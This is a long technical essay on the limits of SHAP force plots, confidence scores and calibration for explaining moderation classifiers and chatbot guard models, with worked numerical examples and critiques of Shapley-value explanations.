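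The plot leaves out interactions. Each word has only one bar, so readers can't see that "process" gets most of its value from appearing with "kill". shapiq's force plot can also show interaction values as separate bars. The example would then have a red bar of 4 for "kill", a blue bar of 2.5 for the pair and a blue bar of 0.5 for "process". This describes what happened much better, but the number of possible bars grows quickly with the length of the comment. A 40-word comment has 780 pairs, before counting larger combinations.

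A force plot also leaves out uncertainty. If the estimate for "kill" ranged from 2 to 3.5 when the software ran with different random seeds, the plot from any one run would show a single bar with no sign of that range. Developers can add ranges to the bars, or at least print them underneath, but the standard plot doesn't show them.

The function that draws a force plot takes in a base value, SHAP values, the features and their names, and some display settings. None of these inputs contains the platform's rules or a human judgment of the text, so the plot can't show the policy rule or the correct label. Correcting the label after a successful appeal would leave the plot unchanged.

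Zia and Malik describe a similar gap for moderators. Someone reviewing an Urdu post can see which words influenced the classifier, but not why they mattered in that post or how they relate to each other. To address this, they send the post, its label and the SHAP values to a language model, which writes a short explanation in the reader's language. In one example, the explanation of the word "infidel" includes the claim that the surrounding language incites violence. That may well be true, but the language model could have worked it out from the post alone, so the explanation doesn't show that the classifier took the violence into account. Zia and Malik have not tested whether these explanations are faithful, and they warn against treating them as independent evidence about the classifier.

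### Reading published plots

*An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (Malik, 2026) illustrates the gap between a force plot and the conclusions people draw from it. Malik trained a classifier on Facebook comments, and it labeled 87% of the test comments correctly. Malik then used force plots to explain four of them, three that the classifier labeled offensive and one that it labeled harmless.

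One offensive comment says that a man is fooling a group it calls the Youthias and that, remarkably, they are falling for it. The word for "moron" has a SHAP value of 0.04, while "become" has 0.06. Malik describes both words as typical of offensive communication, which is hard to accept for "become". Malik then concludes that SHAP has "precisely interpreted the prediction" because the words' values add up with the base value of −4.69. But SHAP values add up by construction, even if the explanation is misleading.

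The base value of −4.69 can't be a probability, so it is presumably in log-odds. The words would then have to add 4.69 to bring the comment to a probability of 0.5. "Become" and "moron" together add 0.10, about 2% of that. Either other words contributed nearly all of the increase, or the plotted output isn't the one that decided the label. Either way, the two highlighted words don't explain why the classifier called the comment offensive.

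Malik is more critical of another plot, for a comment that calls someone the biggest thief. "Thief" has a value of 0.52, but the Urdu word for "is" has 0.51 and "big" has 0.47. Malik reasonably suspects that the classifier has learned which ordinary words tend to appear in offensive comments. A third comment says, in translation, that a party belongs to someone's father and is passing to his younger sister. The plot shades "party" and "father" red. If the classifier relied on those words, the plot would be a reason to doubt the label, since neither is an insult.

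The harmless comment is "He is not a thief, but a good person". "Thief" has a value of −4.3, by far the strongest push away from the offensive label, and "not" has a smaller effect in the same direction. Malik takes this to show that the classifier genuinely understands negation. But if it had learned that "not" reverses "thief", the SHAP values would normally look different. Suppose "thief" alone raised the log-odds by 3, "not" alone did nothing, and the two together lowered them by 2. "Thief" would then get +0.5 and "not" would get −2.5, because adding "not" to "thief" lowers the log-odds by 5.

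With exact Shapley values, "thief" can get a lower value than "not" only if the classifier rates partial texts with "thief" but without "not" as less offensive, on average, than partial texts with "not" but without "thief". Negation should produce the opposite. The approximation, the masking or some quirk of the classifier might explain the result. A simple check would be to delete "not" and see whether the score rises. Malik acknowledges that four comments cannot show how common any pattern is, and that the study does not test whether the explanations are faithful.

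Bhuiyan, Kamarudin and colleagues (2025) claim more for the plot. In *Enhanced Suicidal Ideation Detection from Social Media using a CNN-BiLSTM Hybrid Model*, they write that explaining single cases is essential where "it is important to justify individual predictions". Their force plot shows a post with a score of 0.59 for suicidal ideation. They report that the most influential word appears in red because it raised the score, but they never name it in their discussion. Readers therefore learn from the discussion how to read the colours, but nothing about the post itself.

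A score of 0.59 is also a weak result. Half of the 232,074 posts in the dataset are labeled suicidal, so the classifier's average output is probably close to 0.5. If so, the words in the post together raised the score by only about 0.09. The post would count as suicidal at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6.

The plot also omits anything the software discarded before the classifier ran. Bhuiyan and colleagues kept only the 2,000 most frequent words, removed common function words and shortened posts to 100 words. A rare word or a sentence near the end of a long post might change a human reader's mind, but it can't have a bar in the plot. The labels are a further limitation, because the posts labeled suicidal came from Reddit forums about suicide and depression, while the others came from a forum for teenagers. The classifier may partly have learned to tell the forums apart. Bhuiyan and colleagues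 caution that practitioners could mistake SHAP values for clinical insights, which is hard to reconcile with using the plot to justify a prediction.

### Labels that cannot be read

A force plot can also fail because its words are illegible. Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu run from right to left, and in all but Hebrew the letters join and change shape within a word. Zia and Malik found that SHAP plots often reversed the letters or broke them apart, even though the values were correct.

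They measured the damage by drawing 200 words per language as plot labels and reading them back with text-recognition software. They scored each word by its character error rate, which is the number of corrections needed to recover the word divided by its length, so 0 means perfect recovery. They compared the default plots with a common workaround, which reshapes and reorders the letters in advance, and with their own tool, SHAP-RTL. Each test was run on two versions of Matplotlib, the library that draws the plots.

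| Language | Default, old version | Workaround, old version | Default, new version | Workaround, new version | SHAP-RTL, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

The workaround never helped with Urdu, because the font lacks the special characters that the workaround substitutes. The new version of Matplotlib, released in June 2026, fixes most of the default labels but breaks the workaround in every language. It reorders letters that the workaround has already reordered. The software raises no error when this happens, so a moderation team could update Matplotlib and start producing unreadable explanations without noticing.

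The remaining errors for Urdu mostly come from the limits of the recognition software, which had an error rate of 0.374 even on larger, correctly drawn words. Zia and Malik have not yet tested the plots with native speakers. They also took their measurements in Matplotlib, whereas SHAP's force plot uses JavaScript by default, so the results may differ in a web browser.

SHAP-RTL corrects the force plot's labels but not its layout, which still runs from left to right even though Urdu and Arabic are read from right to left. SHAP-RTL also draws each label as an image, so a screen reader can't read it aloud to a blind moderator or user.

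## What does the confidence score add to the explanation?

A company could answer an appeal with a 99% confidence score and a force plot of the words that led to it. The score largely repeats information in the plot, because SHAP values always add up to the score minus the base value, so anyone who has the plot can work out the score. The score would add something only if it showed how often such labels are right, and most of the classifiers that researchers have tested are too overconfident for that.

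### Why a wrong label can have long bars

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models, which are harm classifiers that screen a chatbot's prompts and responses. One test used harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on chatbots. A guard called WildGuard flagged only one of the 113 prompts with two such words, but with 99.44% confidence.

If WildGuard's base value were 0.05, the SHAP values for that prompt would add up to about 0.94, as they would for a real attack with the same score. The length of the bars therefore can't help a reader tell a correct label from a confident mistake.

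A moderator who sees the longest bar on a harmless word may still suspect an error and reread the prompt, but they are then relying on their own knowledge of the language to check the label. An independent check has to use something the score doesn't already reflect, such as the rest of the conversation or a person's reading of the policy.

### A prediction made with 0.989 confidence

Agreement between several methods can mislead for the same reason. In *Ben-Misandry*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) built classifiers to detect hatred of men in Bengali comments. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model write 5,000 comments in six categories. Four reviewers checked 500 of these and confirmed most of the labels. The best classifier, which averages the probabilities from two language models, put 96.6% of 500 test comments in the right category.

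Nipu and colleagues used SHAP to explain one test comment that the classifier labeled "dominance and derailing" with a confidence of 0.989. This category covers claims of female supremacy and attempts to derail discussions of men's problems. "Custody" had the largest SHAP value, followed by "men". LIME ranked the same words highest, and "custody" is also the word most characteristic of that category in the dataset.

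Nipu and colleagues warn against reading this as strong support for the label. All of these results come from the same synthetic comments, so their agreement shows only that the data are internally consistent. GPT-4.1 may use a narrower set of phrases for each category than real people do, and the classifier may have learned those phrases. Even on the synthetic test set, 5 of the 84 comments that the classifier put in this category belonged elsewhere.

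Nipu and colleagues also point out that "custody" appears in harmless comments about men's issues. A father's real post about a custody hearing might get a high score and a long bar for "custody", and the plot would look as convincing as the published one. Only a test on real comments could show how often this happens, and they leave that test to future work.

### Two insults in one comment

A high score also makes individual bars harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier's log-odds of harm start at −3 for a comment and each of two insults adds 6.

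| Insults present | Log-odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 0.047 |
| Either one | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both | 9 | 0.9999 |

In log-odds, each insult has a SHAP value of 6, and deleting either one lowers the output by 6. In probability, adding either insult alone raises the output by 0.905, but adding it when the other is already there raises it by only 0.047. SHAP averages the two increases and gives each insult a value of about 0.476.

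Deleting either insult would lower the probability by less than 0.05, so the bar of 0.476 for one of them is not the amount the score would fall without that word. With a threshold of 0.9, the comment would still be "harmful" after either deletion, and a user who deleted one insult and reposted the comment could find it blocked again. Either deletion would make the comment "safe" if the threshold were 0.96.

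The bar's length also depends partly on how many other words push the same way, so it doesn't mean that the word has a 47.6% chance of being harmful. If the comment contained four such insults, the probability would still be about 1, but each insult's bar would be half as long, at 0.238. Plotting log-odds avoids this, since each insult keeps its value of 6, but few users would know what a 6 means.

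### What calibration measures

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a share p of the labels it gives with that confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure how far a classifier falls short of this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the predictions into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

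ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in group b and N is the total number of texts. Confidence is the score for the label the classifier chose, so a comment with a harm score of 0.05 is labeled "safe" with a confidence of 0.95. The following numbers are invented.

| Confidence | Comments | Average confidence | Correct labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
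| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 55% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 700 | 0.98 | 88% | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.095. The classifier assigned 84 wrong labels in its most confident group, where an average confidence of 0.98 implies 14.

A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If half the comments in a collection are harmful, a classifier that returns 0.5 for all of them has an ECE of zero. Calibration is also measured over many predictions. Even if 98% of labels with a score of 0.98 are correct, a user who appeals wants to know whether her comment is among the other 2%.

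In moderation, people also disagree about the correct label. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), on the severity of cyberbullying, cites an argument that expected calibration error is unsound in such cases. Suppose six out of ten people find each comment in a set hateful. A majority vote labels all the comments hateful, so a classifier that returns 0.6 for each looks underconfident, even though its scores match the share of people who find them hateful.

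Better calibration may not correct the labels either. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares three hate speech classifiers on comments near the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive", where people often disagree. The average confidence of their errors there fell from 0.710 for the simplest classifier to 0.495 for the most sophisticated, but none of the three was accurate on these comments. A lower score would at least let a moderator see that the label is doubtful without adding up the bars.

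### How well calibrated are guard models?

Many guard models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Their confidence score comes from the relative probabilities of the possible answers. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 datasets. For prompts, average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Meta's original Llama Guard. For chatbot responses, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several guards gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence.

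Accurate guard models could still be badly calibrated. On jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard's F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, was 92.8%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 34.9% on the same prompts.

Liu and colleagues also gave the guards a prompt containing only the word "unsafe". The original Llama Guard assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5% for a blank prompt and 18.2% for this one. If the blank prompt were the reference input, SHAP would put a long bar on "unsafe". The bar would accurately show what moved the score, but the prompt contains nothing harmful.

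*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a way to train guard models to be more robust to changes in wording. This training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on one dataset, but the average ECE across all the guard models was still about 29% after one version of the training.

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards in 2026. Llama Guard 4 had an average ECE of 12.7%, the largest version of Qwen3Guard had 13.8%, and their own guard had the lowest, 8.75%. The datasets differ from those used in 2024, so these averages don't measure progress precisely. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", the error rose to 23.5% for Qwen3Guard and 15.1% for their own guard.

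They also gave the guards each prompt a tenth at a time, starting from the left. Most guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared. After the jump, the score is close to 1, so later evidence of harm can hardly raise it, just as the second insult hardly raised the probability in the example above.

An average expected calibration error (ECE) can hide which texts a classifier gets wrong. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested guard models and small, fairly old general-purpose language models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of only 3% on harmful texts but 73% on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged most of the harmless texts. Someone contesting a removal should care most about the error on harmless texts. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE of the five models Hu ranked, at 12.7%,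 but missed 54% of the harmful texts.

Some guards are much better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one that returns a label directly and has an ECE of 4.3%. The paper compares it with a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning guard's scores are almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, so an operator could not reduce false positives by raising the threshold slightly. With false positives limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

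### Correcting the score

Developers usually correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a number T chosen using held-out data. With T = 3, the log-odds of the comment with two insults fall from 9 to 3 and its probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.953. For the general-purpose models in Hu's test, the best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For the label-only guard, a single temperature cut ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

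With a threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling never changes a label, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number cannot change their sign. It also keeps the proportions of the SHAP plot. If developers recompute SHAP on the corrected log-odds, each insult's value falls from 6 to 2 and the base value moves from −3 to −1, so every bar is a third as long. A wrong label therefore stays wrong, and the plot still shows the same apparent reasons for it.

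A temperature chosen on one kind of text may also fail on another. Liu and colleagues chose temperatures on one dataset and applied them to all the others. The original Llama Guard's average error on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and the average error of the best guard for responses, MD-Judge, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

### What moderation services say about their scores

Commercial services define their scores differently. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a score for the perceived impact a text may have in a conversation. It defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave the discussion. For text, Sightengine's *What do the confidence scores returned by the API mean?* describes the score as "how likely it is that someone would find the text problematic". Both descriptions are about readers'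 reactions, so a score of 0.9 from either service does not mean a 90% chance that a post breaks a particular platform's rules.

The meaning of OpenAI's scores is less clear. OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, advises developers to use a yes-or-no flag for a first decision and then the category scores for purposes such as logging and human-review queues. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes documentation that says the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". But Mozilla.ai, which makes software that connects to the service, calls them calibrated on its page *OpenAI Moderation*.

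Liu and colleagues left commercial services out of their tests because those services' scores can't be read directly as probabilities. That seems the right default for any service without a published calibration test on similar content. The flag also doesn't always match a cut-off of 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user reports an image that OpenAI's service flagged for violence with a score of 0.35. Anyone who saw only that score would probably guess that the image hadn't been flagged.

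### Explaining uncertainty instead of the score

SHAP can divide up quantities other than the score. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) applied it to entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*. For two labels, entropy is 1 bit when each has a probability of 0.5 and 0 bits when one is certain.

The motivating example is a quantity whose average depends only on a feature X and whose spread depends only on a feature Z. Ordinary SHAP gives X all the credit because Z never changes the predicted average. But Z determines how far off the prediction is likely to be, so someone deciding how much to trust the prediction would want to know about Z.

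The comment with two insults shows how explaining the classifier's uncertainty differs from explaining its score. With neither insult, the classifier gives "safe" a probability of 95.3%, and with one, it gives "harmful" the same probability. The entropy is about 0.28 bits in both cases, so the first insult reverses the label without changing the uncertainty. With both insults, the entropy falls almost to zero. Each insult therefore gets a value of about −0.14 bits, which means it makes the prediction more certain.

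Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) extend this method to forecasts with several outputs in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, and stress that each choice of quantity answers a different question. For a harm classifier with two labels, though, entropy depends only on the score. If the user was quoting the two insults to complain about them and the classifier ignored the context, the prediction would be wrong, but the entropy values would be the same and would still indicate near certainty.

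Comparing several classifiers provides new information. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a method that computes attributions for each model in a group and measures how much each feature's attribution varies between models. If some models gave "custody" a large attribution and others gave it almost none, a moderator would have a reason to distrust the bar for that word. But the comparison would miss a mistake that all the models had learned from the same training data.

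The confidence score can give a rough warning that the bars are unstable. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) computes a range for each SHAP value instead of a single number. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the ranges tended to be wider when the two most likely labels had similar probabilities. If the same holds for text classifiers, a score near 0.5 is a reason to trust the bars less. But a wrong decision with a high score would tend to have narrow ranges, which would make it look especially reliable.

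An appeal needs an explanation of the classifier's error. Watson and colleagues discuss LossSHAP, which provides one by dividing up the gap between the prediction and the correct label. But LossSHAP requires the correct label, which is what the user and the company disagree about.

### From a score to an action

A company has to weigh the costs of its mistakes before a score can justify an action. Let R be the cost of removing a harmless post and L the cost of leaving a harmful one up. If a post has a probability p of being harmful, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × L. Removal is the cheaper choice when

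p > R / (R + L)

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed harmful post, the threshold for removing a post is 0.8. If a missed harmful prompt is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold for refusing a prompt is 0.1, which is low enough to block the earlier prompt "How do I kill this process?".

The rule works only if p is calibrated. Suppose a wrongful removal is 19 times as bad as a missed harmful post, which gives a threshold of 0.95. The rule would then remove a post with a score of 0.98. But if only 88% of posts with that score are harmful, the expected harm is 0.12 × 19 = 2.28 for removing the post and 0.88 for leaving it up, so the company should not remove it.

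The relative severity of false positives and false negatives also affects which classifier to use. Hu's formula for a classifier's expected loss is (1 − π) × (false positive rate) + π × λ × (false negative rate), where π is the share of texts that are harmful and λ is how many times as bad a false negative is as a false positive. When 5% of texts are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss of the models compared, at about 0.12, but flagging nothing would have an expected loss of only 0.05. Treating the two mistakes as equally bad can therefore make moderation look pointless when harmful content is rare, so a company has to defend its choice of λ.

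Many systems can also send uncertain cases to a person. When the label-only guard referred the half of cases with the lowest confidence, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The benefit depends on whether mistakes get low scores. In Hu's test, the same policy cut Gemma-2-9B's error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of the remaining cases wrong. Temperature scaling would not help, because it leaves the cases in the same order of confidence. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) instead tries to identify posts that human raters would disagree about, whatever the classifier's confidence.

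A rule that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers misses the classifier's confident mistakes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) uses the term "silent failure rate" for the share of a classifier's errors that it makes with a confidence of at least 0.8. In the invented calibration table above, 84 of the 189 errors have a confidence above 0.9. A company could find such errors by having people review a random sample of confident decisions and choose a label before seeing the score or the plot.

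## Can correct SHAP values misdescribe what the model relied on?

Running SHAP for longer reduces sampling error, but even exact SHAP values can mislead a reader about how a classifier works. One reason is that a word's SHAP value depends on what someone chooses to replace the word with when it is removed.

### The choice of reference

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes SHAP values as answers to the question of why the model returned this output rather than its output for the reference, so changing the reference changes the question. The table shows the log-odds of harm for "How do I kill this process?" with three references. The first row repeats the earlier example, and all the numbers are invented.

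| What replaces an absent word | Neither word | "kill" only | "process" only | Both | SHAP value of "kill" | SHAP value of "process" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mask token | −3 | 1 | −3.5 | −2 | +2.75 | −1.75 |
| Nothing (deletion) | −4 | 2 | −4 | −2 | +4 | −2 |
| Words from "How do I shoot this person?" | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −6.5 |

With a mask token, SHAP compares the classifier's response to a word with its response to a placeholder. If words are deleted instead, the comparison texts include "How do I kill this?", a complete question that sounds threatening on its own. In the last row, "kill" replaces "shoot" rather than filling a gap. That swap lowers the log-odds slightly on average, so the bar for "kill" turns blue.

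All three rows are correct, and the classifier's output for the full prompt is the same in each. One could reply to this objection that a comparison does no harm if readers know what it is. For a removed comment, a sensible reference might be a similar comment that the platform leaves up. An average over many texts is harder to interpret because, as Kumar and colleagues note, there may be no real case whose output equals the average. A company should also choose the reference before it sees the results. Otherwise it could try several and send the user whichever plot makes the removal look most reasonable.

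### Words that occur together

Replacing words also splits up those that normally occur together. "Klux", for instance, rarely appears without "Ku". Suppose a classifier adds 4 to the log-odds for "Ku" and ignores "Klux". If the software replaces absent words regardless of the remaining words, "Ku" gets +4 and "Klux" gets 0. If it fills each gap with words that fit the rest of the text, it will put "Ku" back whenever "Klux" is present. Either word alone then produces the full effect, so each gets +2.

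Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the second approach, which preserves correlations, but their Kernel SHAP algorithm uses the first as an approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the definition should have used the first approach. In their view, dropping a feature should mean intervening on the model's input, and intervening on one feature gives no information about the others. They therefore regard later attempts to improve SHAP by preserving correlations as a mistake.

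Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Preserving correlations can give credit to a feature that the model does not use, as with "Klux". Some researchers welcome this because it can expose a proxy for a sensitive feature, such as neighbourhood for race in lending. But preserving correlations also requires a model of how all the features vary together, and it makes the values depend on which features the developer includes.

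Suppose the four outputs in the first row of the table came from averages that preserve correlations. The developers then add a topic tag that reads "computing" exactly when "process" appears. The tag adds no information and changes none of the outputs. Under Kumar and colleagues' formulas, "process" and the tag would get about −0.67 each, for a total of −1.33, whereas "process" alone had −1.75. The value for "kill" would fall from 2.75 to 2.33. Two audits of the same classifier could therefore report different SHAP values only because one counted the tag.

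Breaking correlations avoids this problem but means running the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. Few people type "How do I … this …?", so the classifier's response to it may be close to arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues also describe how a developer could exploit this weakness by building a model that discriminates on real cases but behaves fairly on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates.

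A moderation classifier could use the same trick. Suppose it adds 4 to the log-odds for a dialect word, but only if the text contains no mask token. In a 20-word post, the penalty appears only when all 20 words are present, so SHAP gives each word an equal share of 0.2. These values are correct, but the plot hides the discrimination. An outside reviewer would need to test the classifier on ordinary posts with and without the dialect word.

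*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses information about which features cause others. That makes sense for income and debt, but it is hard to say which word in a sentence causes another. Janzing and colleagues' approach seems the best of the three for a user who asks why a platform removed a post, since it doesn't attribute the removal to a word that the classifier ignored. It still requires checking that the artificial texts haven't distorted the result.

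Correlated features also make explanations vary from one trained model to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives an example from lending, where income and the debt-to-income ratio contain much of the same information. Across 20 models that differ only in their random seed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. The paper proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and free of ties all at once. Averaging over many models gives a stable ranking, but the correlated features tie.

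For a single removal, the plot should explain the model that made the decision, even if another version would have relied on a different word. But a company that retrains its classifier every week might give different reasons for removing identical posts, and each plot could be correct.

### One plot for two classifiers

SHAP values also average over interactions, so very different classifiers can have the same SHAP values. A second imaginary classifier starts at −3, always adds 2.75 for "kill" and always subtracts 1.75 for "process". The table compares it with the original at a probability threshold of 0.5, or 0 in log-odds.

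| Words present | Original classifier | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 (safe) | −3 (safe) |
| "kill" only | 1 (harmful) | −0.25 (safe) |
| "process" only | −3.5 (safe) | −4.75 (safe) |
| Both | −2 (safe) | −2 (safe) |

The two classifiers have the same base value, output and SHAP values, so their force plots for the full prompt are identical. But if "process" is masked, the original gives the prompt a 73% probability of harm and blocks it, while the additive classifier gives it 44% and lets it through. So a moderator can't tell from the plot whether the classifier overreacts to "kill".

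Many other classifiers would produce the same plot. The SHAP values require only that the output for "kill" alone be 4.5 higher than the output for "process" alone. The two outputs could be 6 and 1.5, for example, which would give "process" alone an 82% probability of harm even though its bar is blue. A 20-word text has about a million partial texts between the empty and the complete one, and the plot puts only 19 independent constraints on their outputs.

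Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that multiplies its features. If the features are independent and each averages zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With values of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature gets 6.67. They link this to the additivity axiom, which suits models that add up the effects of their features but has no obvious justification for other models.

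The equal split is arguably fair as a way to divide credit, because setting any one of the three features to zero would reduce the whole product to zero. But it doesn't describe how the classifier behaves, which is what someone appealing against a block usually needs to know.

Methods that report interactions can distinguish the two classifiers. shapiq's force plot would show a separate bar for the pair with the original classifier but not with the additive one. For longer texts, a plot of single words and pairs still leaves out effects that need three or more words. A remedy that needs less computation is to print next to the plot the text's score with the disputed word removed, which takes one extra call to the model.

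### Long bars on irrelevant features

João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue more broadly that the exact Shapley values used in explanations are "fundamentally flawed", because a feature irrelevant to a prediction can get the largest value.

Their notion of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would remove the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

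*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with only two features. In moderation terms, suppose a classifier checks whether a post links to a banned site and whether it contains an insult.

| Link | Insult | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

The post contains both the link and the insult. The link alone guarantees an output of 1, so it is relevant and the insult is not. To compute the SHAP values, Létoffé and colleagues treat all four combinations as equally likely, which gives a base value of 0.75. The average output is 1 when the link is present and 1.25 when the insult is present.

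Adding the link first raises the output by 0.25, and adding it after the insult lowers the output by 0.25, so the link's SHAP value is 0. Adding the insult first raises the output by 0.5, and adding it after the link changes nothing, so the insult's SHAP value is 0.25. The plot therefore shows a bar only for the insult, even though the user could delete the insult without changing the score.

Whether the insult is relevant in this case depends on what counts as the prediction. If the outputs are log-odds and the threshold is 0, the insult alone also guarantees the label "harmful", because the output is at least 1 whenever the insult is present. The insult is then relevant to the label, though irrelevant to the exact score. Létoffé and colleagues allow for this by letting the user decide how large a change in the output matters.

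Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example about the label itself. A decision tree has four yes-or-no features and returns 1 only if the first is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. When all four are absent, it returns 0. Adding any one of the last three features would change the label, but adding the first never would, so the first is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value of 0.172 is larger in magnitude than the −0.120 assigned to each of the others.

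The long bar reflects a real effect of the first feature on the tree's average output. The tree always returns 0 when the feature is present and returns 1 for three of the eight combinations when it is absent, so its absence raises the average from 3/16 to 3/8. But that increase comes from other inputs. Someone who used the bar to find out why this input got a 0, or how to change that result, would look at the wrong feature first.

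Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. An irrelevant feature had the largest value in only 1.9% of the functions, and in about 0.16% of all the inputs tested. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with misleading values exist for any number of features above two or three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for any number of features from four upwards, some functions give an irrelevant feature the largest value. These proofs don't show that harm classifiers often behave like such functions.

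One objection is that this definition of relevance is too strict. It counts a feature as relevant only if the feature is needed to guarantee a prediction, whereas SHAP measures how much the feature changes the output on average. A word could matter in most contexts and still belong to no minimal sufficient set. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defends the definition by proving that the smallest changes that alter a prediction never involve an irrelevant feature. This is useful to a user editing a blocked post, who can leave the irrelevant words unchanged.

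Another reply is that the functions are artificial. Huang and Marques-Silva respond with further examples, including published decision trees and classifiers with more than two classes. One example is less persuasive because it averages class numbers from 0 to 3, which makes sense only if the numbers measure a quantity. None of these small models is much like a language model classifying a comment.

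The critics also propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function, the score given to each set of features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) introduces several new value functions, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) develops one based on whether a set of features is sufficient for the prediction. If a sufficient set counts as 1 and any other set as 0, the link gets 1 and the insult gets 0. In the decision tree, the last three features get 1/3 each and the first gets 0.

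The repair works well for these examples but would be difficult to apply to text. The software would have to determine whether a few words guarantee the label regardless of the other words, which is hard when the classifier is a large neural network. Usually they would not, because an opening such as "It is wrong to say" could change the label of many comments. Nearly every word might then count as relevant. The repair gives a better definition, but nobody can yet compute the repaired values for most classifiers.

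### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a person can use attributions to predict how a model's output will change when one feature changes. They prove that, without further assumptions, no method of reading SHAP values is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. Linearity requires that, if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another popular method.

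There are also two assumptions. The reference data must include values of the feature outside the small range the person is asking about, and the model must come from a class flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range. Neural networks of a reasonable size are flexible enough.

Suppose someone uses a feature's SHAP value to guess whether raising that feature will raise or lower a model's output. They have a worst success rate among models whose output rises and another among models whose output falls. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves by getting 0.5 on each.

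The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, whose SHAP value is the model's output minus its average output over the reference data. The output can rise, fall or stay flat near the input. In each case, changing the output far from the input can give the average any value. The same SHAP value is therefore compatible with any behaviour near the input.

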